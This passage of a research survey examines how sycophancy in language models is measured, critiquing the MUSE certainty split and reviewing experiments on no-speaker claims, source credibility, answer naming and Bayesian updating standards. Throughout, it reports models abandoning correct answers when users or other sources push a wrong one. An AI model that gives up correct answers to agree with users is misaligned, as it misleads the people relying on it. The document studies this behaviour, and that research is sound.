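With 100 replies, an answer with a probability of 0.99 has a 37% chance of counting as absolutely certain. With the 50 replies that GPT-5.4 gave, the chance is about 60%, so the standard for certainty is slightly looser for GPT-5.4 than for the other models. Collecting more replies would shrink the class of certain answers for every model, and would eventually empty it if every option has some probability. The line between the two kinds of conformity therefore depends partly on how many replies the researchers collect.

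Guo and colleagues defend their choice of k by saying that researchers can adjust it to balance precision against cost, and that 100 or 50 replies gave stable distributions. This defence is reasonable for their graphs, which plot the chance of switching against entropy, because one dissenting reply in 100 raises the entropy from 0 to only 0.08 bits. In the split, however, that one reply moves the question from "pure sycophancy" to "uncertainty-driven conformity", the same label given to a question with evenly divided replies. Huang and Zhang are more cautious about their own unanimous answers, and call unanimity "a finite-sample label".

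A hundred matching replies leave little probability for any other answer, so sampling error alone doesn't make the unanimous answers doubtful in the ordinary sense. A bigger problem is that the entropy comes from the ten-option question, while the model defends an answer it chose from four options. Those four are the right answer and three of the nine wrong ones. If all 100 replies gave the same wrong answer, as in the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, that answer has only a one in three chance of being among the four. In two thirds of such cases, the model has to pick an answer it never gave in the first stage, and MUSE still counts it as certain.

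In one ninth of these cases, the missing answer comes back as the new option the model is asked to consider. If the model accepts it, MUSE records pure sycophancy, even though the model has returned to the only answer it gave in 100 attempts.

The size of this error depends on how many unanimous answers were wrong, which the switch rates don't show. If 40% were wrong, the model's original answer would return as the new option on 4.4% of the zero-entropy questions. If the model always chose it again, this would add 4.4 percentage points to a switch rate that averages between 10.1% and 29.0%. On another 22% of the zero-entropy questions, the model's original answer would be missing from both lists.

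The error is larger in a follow-up experiment on plausible suggestions, where the new option was the wrong answer the model had chosen most often in the first stage. If the model had given the same wrong answer every time, that answer was always the new option. Guo and colleagues report that more plausible suggestions increased both kinds of conformity. But when every reply had been right, the nine wrong options were tied at zero and couldn't be ranked by plausibility. An increase in conformity at zero entropy would therefore have to come mainly from questions the model had answered wrongly every time.

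Measuring entropy on the same four options later given to the model would fix the mismatch. Guo and colleagues plot separate entropies for their different sets of wrong options, but they describe the baseline measure as covering all ten options.

### Switching without a speaker

Even if the model really was certain of Peterhouse, its switch to Downing might not be sycophancy. MUSE's main prompt is an instruction to consider a named alternative option and re-evaluate the question. It includes no claim that the user believes the alternative. Guo and colleagues define sycophancy as alignment with a user's "stated or inferred beliefs", so they could reply that the model infers the belief because the user raised the option. That is possible, but the model might also treat the line as a late addition to an exam question.

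The second follow-up experiment in MUSE compared this neutral wording with two others. In one, the user says they believe the new option is correct. In the other, an attending physician or a panel of senior economists has reviewed the question and suggested that option. On economics, more authoritative wording raised the zero-entropy switch rates of Mistral 3.2 24B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Olmo. For GPT-5.4, it changed only how switching rose with uncertainty. The difference in switching between the neutral and "I believe" wordings is the best estimate in MUSE of the effect of a user's stated belief. The main results use the neutral wording, so their switch rates don't include this effect. The expert wording can't isolate sycophancy either, because a physician's opinion is also evidence about a diagnosis.

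Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, kept the claim and removed the person making it. They tested six tuned open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Each model answered once, and the researchers read its option probabilities. They then inserted six lines in favour of the wrong option with the highest probability and asked again. In the no-speaker control, the prompt says only that some text appeared before the final answer, and each line reads "The answer is" followed by a letter. This is how often the models abandoned an answer that had been right:

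| Text before the second answer | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six claims for an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six claims with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six claims from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six claims from named people in conversation | 66.8% |
| Six claims from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

The claims attributed to no speaker changed between 52% and 70% of the answers whose initial probability was above 0.99. A study that counted every switch away from an answer the model was certain of as sycophancy would include these, although the prompt mentioned nobody to defer to. Initial confidence also predicted poorly which correct answers would change. Its median AUROC was 0.62 across the 42 combinations of model and question set, with a range from below chance to about 0.9.

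The exact wording or choice of option is unlikely to explain the effect. The models abandoned 65.9% of right answers when Hu and Qu paraphrased the six lines, and 60.7% when the lines promoted a random wrong option. Repetition was not necessary in the two models tested with a single line. One line with no speaker changed 91.6% of their right answers, compared with 51.3% for one line from a named speaker.

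In another check, Hu and Qu rescaled the logits behind the second answer at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2, and report that the top answer never changed. Temperature never changes the order of the options, so this result was guaranteed and gives no evidence that the model's confidence in the new answer was sound.

Even in the no-speaker control, the model may attribute the claim to the user, since somebody must have written the prompt. Hu and Qu partly address this by placing the claim in text that doesn't read like a user's opinion. The models abandoned 80.4% of right answers when the claim appeared in a retrieved reference and 67.7% when it appeared in a corrupted log. In a separate test with two models, the rate was between 85% and 99% when the lines were attributed to a person, a database, an expert or a reference, but 52.0% when the same lines were described as an unrelated random string.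 The models seem to have responded partly to whether the text looked like evidence.

The results also don't show that a speaker accounts for only the 12.9 points between the no-speaker control and the expert panel. A model could defer to a speaker when there is one and follow the bare text when there isn't, so the two rates could be similar for different reasons. Hu and Qu's models are also small, and tuned models often give probabilities near 1 to answers they don't reliably get right. The experiment refutes the inference from certainty to sycophancy, but it doesn't measure the amount of sycophancy, and its rates may not apply to frontier models.

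### The user compared with other sources

Shapira and colleagues varied the source of a claim in two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet). They kept questions that each model answered correctly, then added a sentence supporting a wrong option. The sentence attributed the claim to the user, a friend or stranger, an expert, a reference work, or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong option.

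The models followed the user more often than they followed a friend or stranger, so the user's identity had some effect. But they followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. When a professor and the user supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the professor more often. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record, such as being right 90% of the time instead of 20%. A user who relayed a lookup tool's result persuaded most models nearly as often as the tool itself did.

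To check that the models hadn't ignored the instructions about who would see the answer, Shapira and colleagues asked them who would receive their reply and gave them a choice that depended on it. In one version, a model earned 0.8 points for choosing RELAY if the user would see the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. Shapira and colleagues report that the models understood the audience condition and used it when it affected the points, so inattention is unlikely to explain their finding that the audience made little difference.

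Another experiment tested for a shared mechanism by setting 1,000 weights to zero in each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The chosen weights were those whose removal should make sycophantic replies less likely with little effect on neutral answers. Deference to users fell, even on new questions and with new wordings, while performance on general tasks stayed close to the original. But the models also became less responsive to experts, references and tools, including when these would have corrected a mistake.

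About a third of the 1,000 weights selected using examples of sycophancy were also selected when the researchers used only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. When they repeated the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, the overlap was 70% to 85%. Following users and following other sources therefore seem to share only part of a mechanism.

These experiments didn't divide the questions by certainty, so they can't show which source effects would remain at zero entropy. To attribute a switch to the user, a researcher has to compare the model's responses to the same claim from the user and from somebody else, on questions where the model was equally certain.

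### The effect of naming an answer

A prompt can also change a model's answer just by naming a different one. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues measured sycophancy in ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They reported a rate of 61.75% on mathematics problems when the user objected before the model had answered, and 56.52% when the user objected afterwards.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that timing was not the only difference. At the two mildest levels of objection, the early version named an answer and the late version said only that the model was wrong. They added a late objection that did name an answer, which allowed them to measure naming and timing separately. The figures are changes in the follow rate, the share of replies that match the user's answer, in percentage points:

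| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting early instead of late |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer raised the follow rate in all five comparisons, by 49.5 points for Llama's free answers to the mildest objection. Once both versions named an answer, early objections had less effect than late ones in three of the five comparisons, the opposite of SycEval's result. Gupta and colleagues didn't test SycEval's commercial models, so they can't say how much of the original gap came from naming.

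Part of the naming effect is built into the follow rate, because a model that hasn't been shown the user's answer can match it only by coincidence. A better test is how often the model switches from a right answer to any wrong one. On multiple choice, naming a wrong answer raised this rate from 29.3% to 59.2% for Llama. It made no real difference for Qwen3-4B (2.0% without naming and 1.0% with it), although naming the right answer raised the rate at which that model corrected its wrong answers from 13.8% to 42.4%.

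Every MUSE prompt names an alternative answer, so its rate at zero entropy includes any effect of naming one. Tran's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B suggests that this effect can be large. The model lost most of its right answers when the user stated a wrong one, but only 5 of 119 when the user just asked again. However, it lost almost as many when the user objected without naming an alternative, so controlling for naming doesn't remove the need to control for opposition.

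Even the position of a formatting instruction can affect how often a model caves. Gupta and colleagues gave two small models the same 36 questions and the same false arguments. They moved the instruction to reply with a single letter out of the user's objection and into the original question. This increased caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and reduced it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, though that alone would not obviously push the models in opposite directions. The difference between the models was statistically significant before correcting for the number of tests in the paper, but not after the strictest correction.

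### Did alignment training cause it?

Guo and colleagues attribute all switching at zero entropy to alignment training, particularly training on human preferences. But they tested only tuned models, and they acknowledge that isolating the effect of tuning would require comparing them with base models.

Later studies that made this comparison found mixed results. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 30 families of open models through training. In most, the tendency to defer to a user's view or give way under pressure was already present before post-training, which then raised or lowered it. Across 29 families, one measure of yielding rose or fell by a median of 0.11 between the base and final models. Fine-tuning on example replies raised it from 0.10 to 0.27 in Apertus 8B, whereas OLMo 3 7B began to yield much more at an earlier stage, when its training data first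 included instructions.

Yao and colleagues found results closer to Guo and colleagues' account. When the user pushed back after the model had answered, as in MUSE, post-training made the model more compliant, and certainty "moderates but does not remove" this added compliance. So alignment training may well explain some of MUSE's switches at zero entropy. How much it explains could differ between Gemma and Olmo, and we can't determine the amount for either model from zero entropy alone.

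### Choosing again without influence

The "uncertainty-driven" label has a different problem. MUSE ends by asking the model to choose between its original answer and the new option. If the model ignored the conversation and simply chose again, its chance of switching would be:

p(switch) = p(new) / [p(original) + p(new)]

With probabilities of 0.5 for the original answer and 0.2 for the new one, the chance of switching is 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%. With 0.99 and 0.001, it is 0.1%. Even a model that nobody can influence would therefore switch more often on uncertain questions.

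In MUSE's main experiment, this effect is probably modest because the new option is random. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, one wrong option 0.2, three others 0.1 each and the remaining five 0. If it first chose the right answer, the new option is equally likely to be any of the nine wrong ones, so the average chance of switching is (0.2/0.7 + 3 × 0.1/0.6) / 9, or about 9%. The entropy here is almost 2 bits, and a less uncertain question would usually produce fewer such switches. Choosing again could explain a few percentage points of the average differences, but not Llama's rate of 77.2% on economics.

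This matters more when the suggestion is plausible. In the follow-up experiment that suggested the model's most frequent wrong answer, the same model would always be offered the option with probability 0.2 and would switch 29% of the time. We would therefore expect some of the extra conformity that Guo and colleagues found with plausible suggestions even if the model had merely reconsidered.

The formula is only a benchmark, because models that can see their first answer are usually more consistent than it predicts. Huang and Zhang subtracted the actual rate of spontaneous change and still found much larger effects near a model's boundary, so uncertain answers do seem easier to influence.

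Their replays also show that a model can switch its answer after a user's line without deferring to the user. When they put a model's own minority answer into the conversation, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised the rate at which the model returned to its usual answer by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points in nine of ten models. The rate was nearly the same whatever the user's line said, except that a line supporting the minority answer usually reduced it. Most of those switches were returns to the model's usual answer.

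### Sycophancy can also depend on uncertainty

A fixed tendency to side with users is enough to make uncertain answers switch more often than certain ones, even after a researcher has subtracted every spontaneous change. The remaining difference therefore doesn't show that there is a second cause, although Guo and colleagues would take it as evidence of one. They argue that if sycophancy were the only cause of conformity, the switch rate would not depend on uncertainty.

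A model that favored every answer a user suggested by the same amount, regardless of the evidence, would switch mostly when its own answer had only a small lead. MUSE would classify most of these switches as uncertainty-driven, even though all of them came from siding with the user. MUSE could also make the opposite mistake. If a model was certain of Peterhouse but switched because a historian's testimony outweighed its original reasons, MUSE would classify the switch as pure sycophancy.

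Uncertain questions also tend to be harder than certain ones, and the model's first answer to them is more likely to be wrong. Guo and colleagues deliberately ignore correctness because the model doesn't have the answer key when it switches or keeps its answer. That is a fair reason not to judge individual switches by their outcome. But a researcher could still compare the two classes using only questions the model first answered correctly, to check that the difference in switching isn't due to correctness.

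Calling the entropy "epistemic uncertainty" also assumes that it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. We can't tell from one model's answers whether that is true or the question is ambiguous. Better training data would help only if the model lacks knowledge.

### What remains of the split

MUSE does show that an overall switch rate combines certain and uncertain answers, which have very different switch rates, and that this can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models have the same average switch rates on economics questions, 10.1% at zero entropy and 37.6% above it. If the first is uncertain on 5% of the questions and the second on 75%, their overall switch rates are 11.5% and 30.7%. The second would look almost three times as sycophantic, although the two behave identically at the same level of certainty. Reporting the two rates separately, or comparing models at equal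 certainty, avoids this mistake.

Restricting the analysis to questions with zero entropy also helps rule out random changes of answer. When the model's unanimous answer is one of the four options, sampling again should rarely produce a different one. A switch rate of 20% or 30% on those questions would be good evidence that something in the second prompt changed the answers. The cause could be the user's implied opinion, the name of another option, the instruction to re-evaluate, or a combination of these.

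Which explanation is right affects what developers should do about the switches. Shapira and colleagues tried simple remedies for sycophancy, including system prompts that warned models only about deferring to the user. The remedies reduced deference to users but also made models less likely to follow credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open ones). A developer who treated every switch at zero entropy as a flaw could therefore end up with a model that also ignores experts and textbooks when it is confidently wrong.

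## How far should a model move, given its certainty?

A researcher can test whether a model changed its certainty by the right amount after a source contradicted its answer, instead of sorting answers into certain and uncertain. Bayes' rule gives that amount if we know how likely the model's first answer was to be right and how reliable the source is. The researcher can use the model's initial certainty as the probability that its first answer was right, and can state the source's reliability in the prompt.

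### Bayes' rule with two options

Suppose a model has to choose between Peterhouse and King's, and its answer, Peterhouse, has a probability p of being right. This is the prior. An adviser who picks the right college with probability r then says King's. Either Peterhouse is right and the adviser is wrong, which has a probability of p(1 − r), or King's is right and so is the adviser, which has a probability of (1 − p)r. The updated probability of Peterhouse, called the posterior, is the first case's share of the total:

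posterior = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

The rule is simpler in odds:

posterior odds = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r

If the adviser had agreed with the model, the last fraction would be r / (1 − r) instead.

The posterior falls below 0.5 exactly when r is greater than p. An ideal reasoner therefore switches only when the adviser is more reliable than its own answer. The formula assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If both tend to go wrong on the same questions, the posterior changes but the switching point doesn't, as long as r is the adviser's accuracy on questions like this one.

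The same advice can therefore help one model and harm another, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports for nine models. No rule based only on the source's reliability was optimal for any of them, because the value of advice also depended on how competent the model already was.

### An example in which calibration decides the verdict

Suppose the model's raw probability for Peterhouse is 0.98, and a source that is right 80% of the time says King's. The log-odds of 0.98 are 3.89. Dividing by a temperature of 3.3 gives 1.18, which is a probability of about 0.76. Bayes' rule then gives opposite verdicts:

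| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Prior odds | 49 to 1 | 3.25 to 1 |
| Odds after the advice | 12.25 to 1 | 0.81 to 1 |
| Posterior | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Verdict | Keep Peterhouse | Switch to King's |

A model that switched its answer would look far too deferential if judged by the first column and reasonable if judged by the second, even though its logits are the same in both. The better column is the one whose prior matches how often such answers are right.

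Calibration also affects how large a change appears. Advice from this source should lower the log-odds by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, whatever the prior. If the probability at a temperature of 3.3 falls from 0.76 to 0.30, the log-odds fall by 2.03, about one and a half times the right amount. At a temperature of 1, the same logits give a fall in probability from 0.98 to 0.06, and the log-odds fall by almost five times the right amount.

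Advice from an equally reliable adviser is stronger evidence when there are more than two options, because a mistaken adviser has more wrong answers to choose from and is less likely to name any particular one. In the four-college example, the model gave Peterhouse 0.83 and King's 0.11. If an adviser who is right 80% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong colleges names King's, the model should move to about 0.60 on King's and 0.37 on Peterhouse. With only two colleges, a prior of 0.83 would have been just enough to keep Peterhouse as the answer.

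### An adviser with a stated accuracy

Kumaran and colleagues compared models with this standard, using their two-option questions about city latitudes. They set the wrong latitude 50% above or below the true one so that Gemma 3 12B would get about three quarters of the questions right. They computed its initial confidence using the temperature of 3.3 they had fitted on 40,000 other questions.

The researchers then varied three things in a second prompt. They either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They added advice, supposedly from another language model trained on the same data, that gave the same answer, gave the opposite answer, or was neutral, with "xx" in place of an answer. They also stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Because the adviser was fictional, they could combine these conditions freely, and they tested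 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. The averages conceal large differences between the kinds of advice:

| Advice | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 0% | Almost 0% |
| Neutral | 0% | About 12% |
| Opposite answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

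The figure of about 12% is inferred from the published averages for the baseline condition, in which the first answer is hidden and the advice is neutral. The model gets no new information there and can't copy its earlier answer, so its answer can change only because of random sampling or small differences in the prompt. Without this baseline, a researcher might attribute all of the 85.0% to the advice. The baseline also shows that asking twice didn't disturb the confidence measure for Gemma 3 12B, since average confidence in the first answer was almost the same both times.

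Gemma changed its mind less often when its initial confidence was higher. In the baseline condition, the rate of change fell in a straight line as confidence rose. When the first answer was hidden and the advice contradicted it, the rate stayed near its maximum and then dropped steeply. Kumaran and colleagues located the confidence at which the model changed its answer half the time. For an ideal reasoner, this is simply the adviser's accuracy:

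| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is guessing and should have no influence, but Gemma abandoned most answers it held with confidence below 0.77. A confidence of 0.77 corresponds to a raw probability of about 0.98, so random sampling can't explain the switches. A model can therefore respond sensibly to its own certainty and to the adviser's accuracy while still giving the adviser far too much weight.

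The excess was specific to disagreement. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.095 times as far. The response to agreement counts against one possible explanation, that Gemma took the prompt's wording literally. The prompt said, for example, that the adviser's answer "has a 70% chance of being correct". A model that took this literally would ignore its prior and give its own answer a probability of 0.30 when the adviser disagreed, which would be an overreaction. But it would also react too weakly to agreement when it started out confident, which Gemma didn't do on average.

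### The pull of the first answer

In an ordinary chat the model can see what it said before, and this had a large effect of its own. With neutral advice, showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21, though it had learned nothing. The table gives the average gap between the final confidence in the first answer and the ideal figure for three models. Negative numbers mean that the model lost too much confidence:

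| Condition | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral advice, answer hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Neutral advice, answer shown | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Opposite advice, answer hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Opposite advice, answer shown | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

In the two Gemma models, the attachment to a visible answer roughly cancelled the overreaction to disagreement, so on average Gemma 3 27B moved almost exactly as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. GPT-4o still moved much too far, changing 83.8% of its visible answers after opposing advice, compared with 39.2% for Gemma 3 12B. But GPT-4o's confidence also fell by 0.15 in the baseline condition, so about half of its apparent overreaction with the answer hidden may come from being asked again.

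Follow-up experiments with Gemma 3 12B tested why the model was attached to its first answer. On a trivial task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the model changed its answer in 8.8% of cases when the prompt showed its real first answer and in 74.5% when the prompt presented a wrong answer as the model's own, so copying the displayed answer doesn't explain the attachment. The attachment disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar "ownership bias" in six models, which assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

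Kumaran and colleagues argue that simple sycophancy can't explain their results, because a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement. The asymmetry is good evidence against a general tendency to trust advice too much. It is weaker evidence about deference to users, because the adviser was always another language model, never the user.

The comparison with Bayes' rule also depends on how well temperature scaling calibrates the model's confidence. After scaling, Gemma's calibration error was still 0.09. An error of that size would change the right decision in the worked example, since the model should keep its answer if the true prior is 0.85 but switch if it is 0.76. The researchers fitted the temperature to answers given before any advice. Sicilia and colleagues found that a token probability can mean something different once a user has suggested an answer, so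 the final confidence may be less well calibrated than the initial confidence. This difference in calibration affects the estimates of how far confidence moved more than it affects the switching points, which depend only on initial confidence and the model's final choice.

### Checking a model against its own probabilities

BASIL, the framework by Atwell and colleagues, applies Bayes' rule to questions that may have no agreed answer. Its three tasks are forecasting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether it is acceptable in a given country. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, the researchers ask the model to state the probability of X, the probability of X given E, and the probability of E if X is true and if it is false. The posterior that would be consistent with the model's other answers is:

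P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)]

For example, a model might give a negotiation a 50% chance of ending in a deal. It might also give the buyer a 60% chance of raising the offer if there will be a deal and a 20% chance if there won't. Once the buyer has raised the offer, these estimates imply that the chance of a deal is 30% / (30% + 10%), or 75%. If the model gives 80%, it has raised its estimate too far given its own earlier estimates, whether or not a deal follows.

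To look for sycophancy, the researchers ask for the posterior again after adding an opinion. In one condition, a named third party believes that X will happen. In the other, the user does. If the model's figure rises from 0.80 to 0.84 for the third party and to 0.90 for the user, its log-odds have risen by 0.27 and then by another 0.54. BASIL counts only the second rise as sycophancy specific to the user. These are the average shifts in log-odds, with the model asked once for each probability:

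| Model | No opinion to third party | Third party to user | No opinion to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

All six models moved further for the user than for a third party, but the difference varied widely between models. A shift of 0.62 would take a probability from 0.50 to 0.65, while a shift of 0.07 would take it only to 0.52. Most of GPT-4o mini's movement also occurred when a third party held the opinion, so a simple before-and-after test would have overstated its deference to users about fivefold.

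With the third-party condition, BASIL doesn't need a stated reliability, but it has to assume that the user's opinion is as reliable as a stranger's. This is reasonable when the prompt contains no information about either person. In real conversations, users often know more than a stranger about the situation they describe, which would justify a larger shift.

Atwell and colleagues also measured whether the user's opinion moved models further from the consistent posterior. When a model had already overreacted to the evidence, an opinion that pushed it further the same way necessarily increased its error. When a model had reacted too weakly, the opinion usually brought it closer to the consistent posterior, which the researchers describe as being right for the wrong reason. The models were already so inconsistent that the user's opinion barely changed the average error, which was 0.306 without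 it and 0.309 with it.

Calibrating only the prior made the inconsistency worse, because the model's stated posterior still rested on the old prior. Adjusting both the prior and the posterior reduced it. The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent posteriors. The user-specific shift fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the trained model had mostly stopped distinguishing the user from other people. Its total shift fell by only a third, and when the researchers averaged five estimates per question, the total shift rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

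### Training against sycophancy can reduce useful updating

A lower switch rate isn't always an improvement if a model can move too little as well as too far. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two failures separately in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the prompt included a reference note supporting the right one.

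Before any extra training, the models abandoned between 17.1% (Qwen3 8B) and 73.6% (Llama 3.2 3B) of their right answers under pressure, averaged over four datasets. When given the note, they corrected 53.7% to 64.1% of their wrong answers. The correction rate fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when the user presented the same note as their own view, beginning with "I think".

The researchers then trained the models to prefer replies that kept a right answer under pressure. This reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset; the four exceptions all used Qwen3. In nine of those 12, the model also became worse at correcting itself on at least one of the two versions of the note. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 32.9 points less often but corrected itself 53.7 points less often after a reference note. Training the models both to keep right answers and to correct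 wrong ones helped, but Ma and colleagues still count seven of the 16 combinations as trade-offs.

This trade-off isn't inevitable. On PopQA, the same kind of training made Llama 3.1 give way 41.9 points less often and correct itself about 10 points more often. Some of the nine trade-offs were slight, since a fall of 1.2 points on one version of the note was enough to count. The two behaviours are hard to separate, possibly because many of the same neurons contribute to both. On one dataset, the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour had between 32 and 45 in common, depending on the model.

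The study classifies changes as rational according to whether the first answer was correct, not how certain the model was. Llama 3.1 answered only 35.1% of the PopQA questions correctly. A model with that record has good reason to become less certain of any answer when somebody objects, even if the answer is correct. Some of the "unsupported yielding" may therefore be consistent with Bayes' rule. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) has a similar problem in how it measures stubbornness. It counts a model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer when the prompt contains a document supporting another, but the researchers deliberately made those documents contradict the facts. A model that is rightly certain of the fact might do best to give the document little weight.

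### When nobody states the source's reliability

Kumaran and colleagues could calculate the ideal response because they told the model how accurate the adviser was. Shapira and colleagues point out that a source's informativeness is usually unknown in conversation. If a model has a calibrated prior of 0.76 for its answer and the user disagrees, the posterior is 0.68 if the user is right 60% of the time, 0.45 if 80%, and 0.15 if 95%. The accuracy a researcher assumes therefore largely determines whether the model is judged to have moved too far or not far enough.

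*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) gave models a piece of information either as something they had learned or as something that "someone said", then recorded how far their stated probabilities moved. In all 15 set-ups, the models moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, hearsay moved the models 2.0 to 8.9 points less than learned information did, which is the right pattern. Jhang makes no claim about whether any movement was too large or too small, because the dataset gives only the correct direction.

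Another solution is to choose questions on which the user's view should count for almost nothing. Botas and colleagues use widely discussed claims about the world, on which an ordinary user is unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks, and remove prompts that supply any such evidence. Ideally, the model then wouldn't move in response to the user's stance, so the researchers need neither a prior nor a reliability. Their score is the slope of the model's expressed log-odds against the user's, multiplied by 100. Among current flagship models, it ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, whose expressed log-odds moved a little over a quarter as far as the user's. The method can't be used where users know something relevant, such as their own symptoms.

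A researcher can also work backwards from the change to calculate how reliable the user would have to be to justify it. With two options, a switch from a calibrated certainty of 0.97 is justified only if the user is right more than 97% of the time on such questions. If the model's confidence in its first answer fell to 0.30, it responded as though the user were right about 99% of the time, and readers can judge whether that is plausible for the user in the prompt. This method does not require knowing the user's exact reliability, but it does require a calibrated prior. If a model's answers with a raw probability of 0.97 are right only 75% of the time, a user who is right 80% of the time is reason enough to switch.
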